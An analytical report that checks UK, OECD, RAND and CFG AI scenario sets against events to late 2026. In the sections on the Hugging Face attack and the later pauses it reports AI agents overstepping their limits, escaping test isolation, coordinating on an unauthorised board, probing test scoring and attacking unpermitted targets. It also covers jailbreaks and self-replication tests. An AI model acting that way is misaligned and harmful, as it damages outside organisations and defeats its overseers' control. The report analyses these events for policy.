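Adding the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios would have meant more drafting and longer interviews. DHSC could have avoided most of that work by keeping its three futures and adding only one, in which advanced AI exists but patients, staff and courts limit its use. GO-Science accepts that such a future is possible, and adding it wouldn't contradict DHSC's assumption about AI capability.

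### Claims, workshops and citations

Evidence about the rest of government is weaker. In her foreword to the 2026 set, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that officials across government have used the first set to stress-test policies. Her office adds that it is in "regular demand". These claims are plausible, since repeated requests would be a good reason to write a second edition. But they come from the organisation that made the scenarios, and they name no policy, so it is unclear whether officials changed any policies because of the scenarios or only read a summary.

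The Treasury, the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the other departments in the 2026 workshops helped to make the scenarios, but that doesn't mean they have used them. Taking part may still have had some effect, because an official who spends a day arguing about how AI might displace workers probably leaves with a few new questions.

Departments that want to do more can also get help from GO-Science. It often works with departments to turn early signs of change into scenarios, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*. Its *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* page lists training and an advisory service for civil servants. Neither source includes figures on how many departments have asked for this help with AI.

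Some officials write their own AI scenarios. In *How AI will reshape government analysis*, James Ancell, head of foresight at the Cabinet Office's Joint Data and Analysis Centre, considers three futures for the work of government analysts: people lead it, AI assists them, or AI drives it. GO-Science encourages teams to write specialised scenarios like these, but Ancell may not have started from its set, since anyone thinking about automation might arrive at the same three.

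A week before the Bletchley summit, GO-Science published the short version of the first set in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* to build a shared understanding. It stated that this was not a policy paper and hoped that readers would challenge its conclusions. The publication date shows only that delegates had the chance to read the five futures, which they could have found useful without basing any decision on them.

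References in Parliament would be stronger evidence, because MPs have no stake in GO-Science's reputation. There are no known parliamentary citations of the UK scenarios, but Dutch MPs questioned a minister about *Europe 2031*, which tells a single story. One likely reason is that *Europe 2031* describes what will go wrong if politicians do nothing, while GO-Science's five futures don't give an MP anything specific to demand.

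The OECD's four capability paths have the clearest record of reaching other governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI involving more than 100 experts, presents all four as plausible by 2030. The OECD worked with the report's team to include them. The countries at the Bletchley summit asked for this series of reports, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

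The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, the same day as the OECD's paper. A press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said the report's findings would inform discussions at India's AI Impact Summit later that month. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources then summarised the report for Australian readers in *International AI safety report 2026*, explaining that AI progress might slow, level off or continue before 2030.

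An official in Canberra who had never opened the OECD working paper could therefore have come across its main idea, which matters because the scenarios are meant as a common baseline. But the safety report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it can't show what a government should do differently if progress stalls. It also includes the four paths without the nine scales that make the OECD's set useful for comparing ministries' plans.

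GO-Science may also have drawn on the OECD paths for the UK scenarios. Its three capability trajectories look much like the upper three of the OECD's four, down to AI that completes month-long projects and learns through regular automated retraining. It has no equivalent of the OECD's fourth path, on which progress stalls. Hamish Hobbs, who co-wrote the OECD paper, had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and was one of the outside experts for the UK set.

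Think tanks have recorded a few uses of their own scenario sets, such as CIGI's Ottawa workshop and CFG's scoring of policies for Europe. RAND wrote its crisis exercises separately from its eight futures, so they don't count as a use of that set. The think tanks' accounts show who took part and what they discussed, but finding out whether an official later acted differently would require asking that official's department.

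### Has any decision changed?

No known published case shows a UK department changing a decision because of these scenarios. DHSC's account comes closest, but it describes a method rather than a changed decision. The record shows that governments received the OECD's paths, but it doesn't connect the paths to any decision.

The scenarios may have changed decisions without anyone reporting it. Officials usually advise ministers in private, and few departments would want to announce that their first plan would have failed. The 2026 set had also been public for less than four months by early October. Recency doesn't explain the lack of examples from the first set, whose text dates from January 2024 and whose authors had more than two years to find one they could describe without embarrassing anyone.

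It is also hard to prove that a scenario changed a policy. If a department shortens an AI contract from ten years to three after a stress test, the Treasury may already have been pressing for a shorter one. A test can be worthwhile even if nothing changes, because a plan that holds up in five different scenarios deserves more confidence than an untested one.

GO-Science wants the scenarios to help officials understand AI's possible futures better and produce policies that hold up in more of them. It doesn't base its case for their value on particular decisions. McLean's stated aim is for the scenarios to become a shared baseline, so that departments plan consistently. This would help avoid plans that look sensible separately but conflict, as they would if the Treasury counted on income tax from office workers whom another department expected AI to replace.

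The example of the health department (DHSC) shows how easily departments could lose their shared baseline. DHSC kept three of the five futures and changed the meaning of four uncertainties. Another department could keep only the two that DHSC dropped, and both could then report that their plans had passed a test against GO-Science's scenarios. GO-Science should not forbid changes, because departments need to adapt the futures to their own work, but it could ask each department to run at least a short test against all five before concentrating on a few.

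GO-Science could also ask each team for a page of notes before the exercise and another six months later. The first would record the plan and how confident the team was in it. The second would record what the test found, what the team changed and what else influenced the change. GO-Science could publish a summary without naming the policies. If 20 departments tested their plans and none changed anything, GO-Science would have reason to suspect that officials were bringing plans they had already settled on.

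## How the assumptions compare with events to late 2026

A department that tests a plan against these scenarios also needs to know whether they are out of date. Each scenario describes a possible future, so it hasn't failed just because it hasn't happened. The department can check whether the starting assumptions held, whether events have stayed within the range of the scenarios, whether things happened sooner than assumed, and whether anything important has happened that none of the scenarios includes.

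Comparing AI capability in 2026 with the range of scenarios can rule out slow progress but not fast progress, because developers rarely lose an ability once they have it. If AI can already do more in 2026 than a scenario allows for 2030, that scenario is wrong, but a scenario in which AI outperforms every expert by 2030 can't be ruled out until then. The fact that fast scenarios remain possible is no reason to expect the fastest. Adoption, security and cooperation can move in either direction, so a scenario that looks wrong on those in 2026 could still come true.

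### The first UK set after three years

GO-Science gave each of its 2023 futures turning points in 2025, so readers can now compare them with what happened.

| Future | Expected in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | A conflict disrupts chip supplies, and open-source developers manage with less computing power | No conflict cut off chips, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for a fraction of what Western rivals spent |
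| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | General-purpose systems sold well, and their developers' revenues multiplied |
| Wild West | Criminals get add-ons for open-source models | Criminals and states misused AI, including leading closed models |
| Knife's Edge | A new model design ends fears of a stall | Models trained to reason before answering brought large gains |
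| AI Disappoints | Systems make too many mistakes, and investors pull out | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

Knife's Edge matches events best, although AI advanced through new training methods and most leading models kept the transformer design of 2017. Unpredictable Advanced AI has roughly the right mechanism, but Chinese developers had to economise on chips because of American export controls rather than a war. In the Wild West, the danger comes from open models. But Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Chinese espionage campaign had used its closed models, and that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

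The broader assumptions have done better than the turning points.

| Subject | What the 2023 set assumed or allowed | Record to early October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Leading models keep improving; at the low end, AI in 2030 only responds to requests | Time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, up from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 | Assumption held; low end overtaken |
| Concentration | A few companies stay at or near the frontier | A few American companies lead, with Chinese ones close behind | Held |
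| Open-weight lag | Access is either tightly controlled or open | Open-weight models match closed ones after about three months | Falls between the futures |
| Safety | Safeguards either keep pace or fall behind | Safeguards are stronger, but testers still break them | Mixed |
| Adoption | From 2 to 5 out of 5 | About one UK firm in four uses AI; ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 | Within range |
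| Cooperation | Never above 3 out of 5 | Britain and America declined to sign the 2025 AI summit's declaration; the US and China agreed to talks in September 2026 | Within range |

Capability has changed the most. In 2023, Auto-GPT, a well-known agent, used GPT-4 to split a goal into steps, but users complained that it often got stuck in a loop. GO-Science asked whether truly autonomous agents would be available by 2030. By 2026, its second report described leading systems as already highly autonomous.

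AI Disappoints no longer fits the technology, because it assumes that AI will still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scenario's account of customers and investors could still hold, because people can be disappointed with a product that does well in tests.

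The predicted date of a training-data shortage has moved later. The first edition cited an estimate that developers might run out of high-quality language data as early as 2026. The second says that public text written by people may run out before 2030, and that images, video and machine-generated data might make up for it. An official who hears that a shortage will stop AI progress in three years should check how earlier predictions turned out.

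The three-month lag for open-weight models is the clearest gap in the 2023 set. GO-Science, citing Epoch AI for the figure, says three months matters in a race between developers but hardly matters for adoption by society. A rule that covers only closed models would therefore give a regulator about three months before open-weight models caught up.

The lag may have grown since. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model, about a fifth lower, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Index points don't convert directly into months of lag.

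The evidence on safety fits neither end of the 2023 scale. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a way to override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But finding one for biological misuse took experts about 40 times as much effort on one model as on another released six months earlier. Safeguards can improve greatly and still fail against a determined expert, but the 2023 scale does not distinguish between safeguards keeping up and systems being safe.

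The institute also tested the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In 2025 the best models could often obtain money and computing power in simplified tests, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep access to it. In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, much more skilled agents hijack computers, a level of ability the tests had not yet shown.

GO-Science's first edition noted that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for three months in a row in 2023, a dip that turned out to mean little. People took up AI for company sooner than many planners probably expected. In an AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4 per cent did so daily. The first edition included AI companions in its positive vision, but the second puts them in the Slow Burn scenario, where many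 young people depend on them and have less reason to form human relationships.

### The 2026 UK set against its own evidence

GO-Science's second report contains two very different speeds for the same trend. It reports that time horizons rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, which is one doubling roughly every three months. The evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months, and the report doesn't reconcile the two.

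Both estimates can be right, because they cover different periods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and between six and seven months since 2019. Starting from March 2024 also makes growth look faster, because GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and the frontier hardly moved over the next year. Counting from GPT-4 gives about 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months.

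Other recent estimates are close to that. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's horizons at 80 per cent success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

When AI reaches a given task length depends on the doubling time and the number of doublings left. A working month is about 167 hours, so getting there from 12 hours takes about 3.8 doublings (log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8). The table extends the trend from February 2026 to that length and to the lengths that Hobbs and colleagues arrived at for two of the OECD's paths.

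| Task length | Where it appears | Doublings from 12 hours | One every 3 months | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | OECD's Progress Slows, mid-2030 | 2.0 | August 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| 167 hours | UK middle path, by 2030 | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 585 hours | OECD's Progress Continues, mid-2030 | 5.6 | July 2027 | End of 2027 | May 2029 |

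At all three speeds, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a working month well before 2030, the date on the UK's middle path. Its horizon would have to double only about once a year to reach that length in January 2030 (3.8 doublings in 47 months). By this measure, the path that GO-Science calls a continuation is a considerable slowdown.

The bigger problem is with the slow path, whose two futures have progress slowing after 2028 and AI in 2030 doing software tasks that would take a person days. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2028, it would reach about 350 hours, or two working months. Even if progress stopped in January 2028, the horizon would be close to 120 hours, or three working weeks. The slow path therefore needs either an earlier slowdown or a stricter definition of what AI can do.

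A stricter definition is reasonable, because these horizons cover only software tasks at partial reliability, and GO-Science didn't just extend one benchmark. A ministry wouldn't give a month-long project to a system that fails half the time. If a model's horizon at 80 per cent success is a fifth of its horizon at 50 per cent, reaching a working month at the higher standard takes another 2.3 doublings. That moves the date to about March 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or September 2029 if each takes seven. Messier work, such as negotiating a contract, might take longer. On that reading, "by 2030" is a sensible date for work in general but late for software.

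The trend may also slow. GO-Science notes that much of the growth in horizons may come from equally rapid growth in computing power, and would slow if computing power grew more slowly. Small measurement errors matter much less. In March 2026, METR corrected a fault that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter, but a correction of that size moves the dates in the table by only one or two months.

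METR's chart can no longer be used to follow the trend in task length closely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and notes that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. There is no known METR figure for GPT-6 Astra. In autumn 2026, AI could therefore pass the 48 hours assumed in the OECD's Progress Slows scenario without METR's current tests showing it. A department that wants to use task length as an early warning will need longer tests.

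Anthropic's temporary shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which began three days before GO-Science published the new set, was an early test of the assumption that the UK keeps its access to foreign models. The assumption may well hold until 2030, but a department should not treat it as safe.

### The OECD, RAND and CFG

The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario appears to underestimate progress in software. Its curve levels off at 4 hours, but METR measured 12 hours in the month the paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence only up to October 2025, so the gap mainly shows how quickly such work becomes outdated. Progress could still stall, but it would have to do so at a higher level.

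Other parts of the path still describe AI fairly well, including its failure to learn after release. GO-Science reports that current systems still have no natural way to learn continually from experience, and that retraining can make them forget what they had learned. A ministry can therefore still use the scenario when considering the risk of an AI system repeating the same mistake, but not when planning its software budget.

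Pavel and colleagues gave RAND's eight futures no dates, so there is less to check. Their premise, that AGI will arrive, remains untested. Events so far fit the half of their grid in which several developers race closely, because no company has a lasting lead. Chips still give the United States an advantage. GO-Science describes a decisive American lead in computing power, but expects China's energy production capacity to matter more in the longer term. An official could cite the American lead to argue for the New '90s future, or China's energy capacity to argue for Cold War 2.

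CFG's stories are easier to check because they contain dated events.

| Story | What CFG describes, and when | Record to early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress flattens by late 2026, and money for huge training runs dries up | Progress and spending both continued |
| Big AI | Chinese developers are more than a year behind by early 2027 | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about three months behind |
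| Arms race | AI finds unknown flaws in widely used software in mid to late 2026, and Washington starts a secret project | OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating on 1 September; outsiders couldn't see a secret project |
| Take-off | By mid-2026, AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast | AI wrote most of Anthropic's new code, with no clear jump in the pace of results |
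| Diplomacy | An AI agent escapes in late 2027 and frightens governments | OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026 |

CFG's Plateau scenario has matched events least well. The four biggest American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). A crash could still produce a plateau, but later than in CFG's scenario.

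The cyber forecast in Arms race was good. The AI Security Institute had seen the trend early in its own tests, where models completed 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 it also first tested a model that could complete a task meant for experts with ten years' experience. But CFG wrote dozens of dated events into five stories, and some would probably have come true by luck. No single story fits the record, so a government that had picked one in 2025 would have been wrong about something important.

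### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, less than a month after the second UK set came out, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills, as it explains in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

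OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concludes that they mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

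Anthropic had similar but smaller incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Several sets include a similar event, but most date it later or place it after a product's release. The July agents coordinated on a large scale at least three years earlier than Open Frontier requires of its rogue systems, though there is no report that they evaded shutdown once OpenAI acted against them. Open Frontier also blames mainly open-weight models, which are harder to monitor, whereas the real agents belonged to one of the best-funded closed developers.

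The Ottawa workshop's scenarios assume that people can control AI below the level of superintelligence. The July attack is also strong evidence against that assumption.

The closest match is Nova, the escaped agent in CFG's Diplomacy. Like Nova, OpenAI's agents seem to have broken rules while pursuing a task people had set. Neither case requires an AI that hates people or wants to rule them. But CFG placed Nova's escape more than a year later, after Nova had reached millions of users.

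The timing of the harm matters for regulators. Nova passes a government test before its staged release and the harm comes afterwards, whereas the real attacks happened during tests, before any release. A law that required developers to test a model before selling it would not have prevented those attacks, and might have led to more such tests. A law on how developers isolate models during training and testing would have been more useful. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, a cautious company does warn that people could lose control of AI during training, but not until 2029.

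RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise was realistic in one respect, the time needed to trace an attack to AI agents. Investigators in the game needed a week to learn that AI agents were to blame, and OpenAI identified its agents a week after the real attack ended. The real case was much easier to handle because one company owned the agents and could stop them, whereas the agents in the exercise belonged to nobody.

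### Pauses and talks

The incidents led developers to halt some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. It describes both steps in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

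In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

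OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The next day, the Chinese government used a plainer name for the dialogue, "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

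| Set | Developers pause training for safety | A developer withholds a model for safety | The US and China talk about AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | No | No; delays are due to poor performance | No |
| GO-Science, 2026 | No | Partly; developers in Take-Off stop releasing open-weight models | No; allies agree standards in Augmented Growth |
| OECD | No | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
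| RAND | Only under a treaty, with cheating | No | Yes, in the treaty |
| CFG | A company calls for it in 2029 | Yes, after government tests in early 2027 | Yes, through a presidential hotline |

CFG's Diplomacy matches most of the actual sequence, from an incident to a pause to a direct line between Washington and Beijing. But in the scenario the US president asks companies to stop deploying new systems, whereas in 2026 the companies stopped first and Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. That day he and six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. CFG was right that an incident could change developers' behaviour but overestimated how strongly the American government would respond.

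It is also doubtful that the attack caused the talks, because the May discussions that CNAS reported came two months earlier. The attack may have given both sides more to discuss.

The UK sets omit voluntary pauses, which is a serious gap. In their slow futures, a shortage of chips or data holds AI back, and governments can expect the slowdown to last until the shortage ends. A company can end its own pause as soon as it trusts its safeguards or fears a rival. Officials who judge progress by the models on sale will also underestimate what exists during a pause. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra existed in October 2026, but the public couldn't use it.

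Short pauses would hardly change the long-term dates. If the horizon doubles every four months and all progress stops for six months, AI reaches a horizon of one working month in November 2027 instead of May. Only a worldwide halt of more than two and a half years would delay that past the start of 2030. The pauses so far lasted weeks or had no announced end date, and they covered particular kinds of work at a few companies.

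A test by the AI Security Institute may explain why OpenAI hesitated. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra, without its cyber safeguards, a task in a simulated network. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model also attacked targets it had no permission to touch, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The more capable of the two models behaved worse, and the more hopeful scenarios, such as Augmented Growth, need developers to reverse that pattern.

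### Evidence for the slower futures

AI has spread through firms much more slowly than its abilities have grown. GO-Science cites figures showing that a quarter of UK firms use AI, and that less than a third of the staff in those firms use it. If all firms were the same size, under one employee in twelve would use AI. The real share may be higher, because large firms use AI more.

AI use by American firms is also modest. The share using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, it would reach half in early 2031.

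Large companies have adopted AI agents faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

Software is a useful case because AI is so good at writing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Human work is probably the limit here, as it is when staff have to review AI-drafted decisions, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

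Some obstacles have little to do with how good AI is. GO-Science cites research in which 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they had rated AI's advice more highly. The obstacles may still weaken. The AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 public connections between AI systems and outside tools, and found that new finance connections increasingly let AI trade or transfer assets on its own.

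AI's effects on jobs are small overall and concentrated among the young. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This closely resembles Slow Burn, in which losses mostly affect junior staff, but it doesn't rule out Transformation Economy, in which mass displacement begins only in 2029.

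In late 2026, capability is rising fast, but adoption is limited and few jobs have been lost. None of the futures in the second UK set has this combination, because the set ties adoption to capability. This may be only a delay of a few years while firms learn to use what they have bought, but a department planning for 2027 or 2028 still needs a scenario that covers it.

Take-Off depends on AI speeding up research on AI. AI companies' own figures suggest that this is happening. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the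 road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Agents did less well in an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave them the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of their results. Two papers is a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, the best models should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024. In CFG's Take-off, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, which would be about 21 points a year if the index rose in proportion to research progress.

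Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up markedly around April 2024, but AI agents could do little research then, so new training methods are a more likely cause. On the current trend, the best model would score about 181 in September 2027. A score near 190 by then would be a reason to take the Take-Off scenario more seriously.
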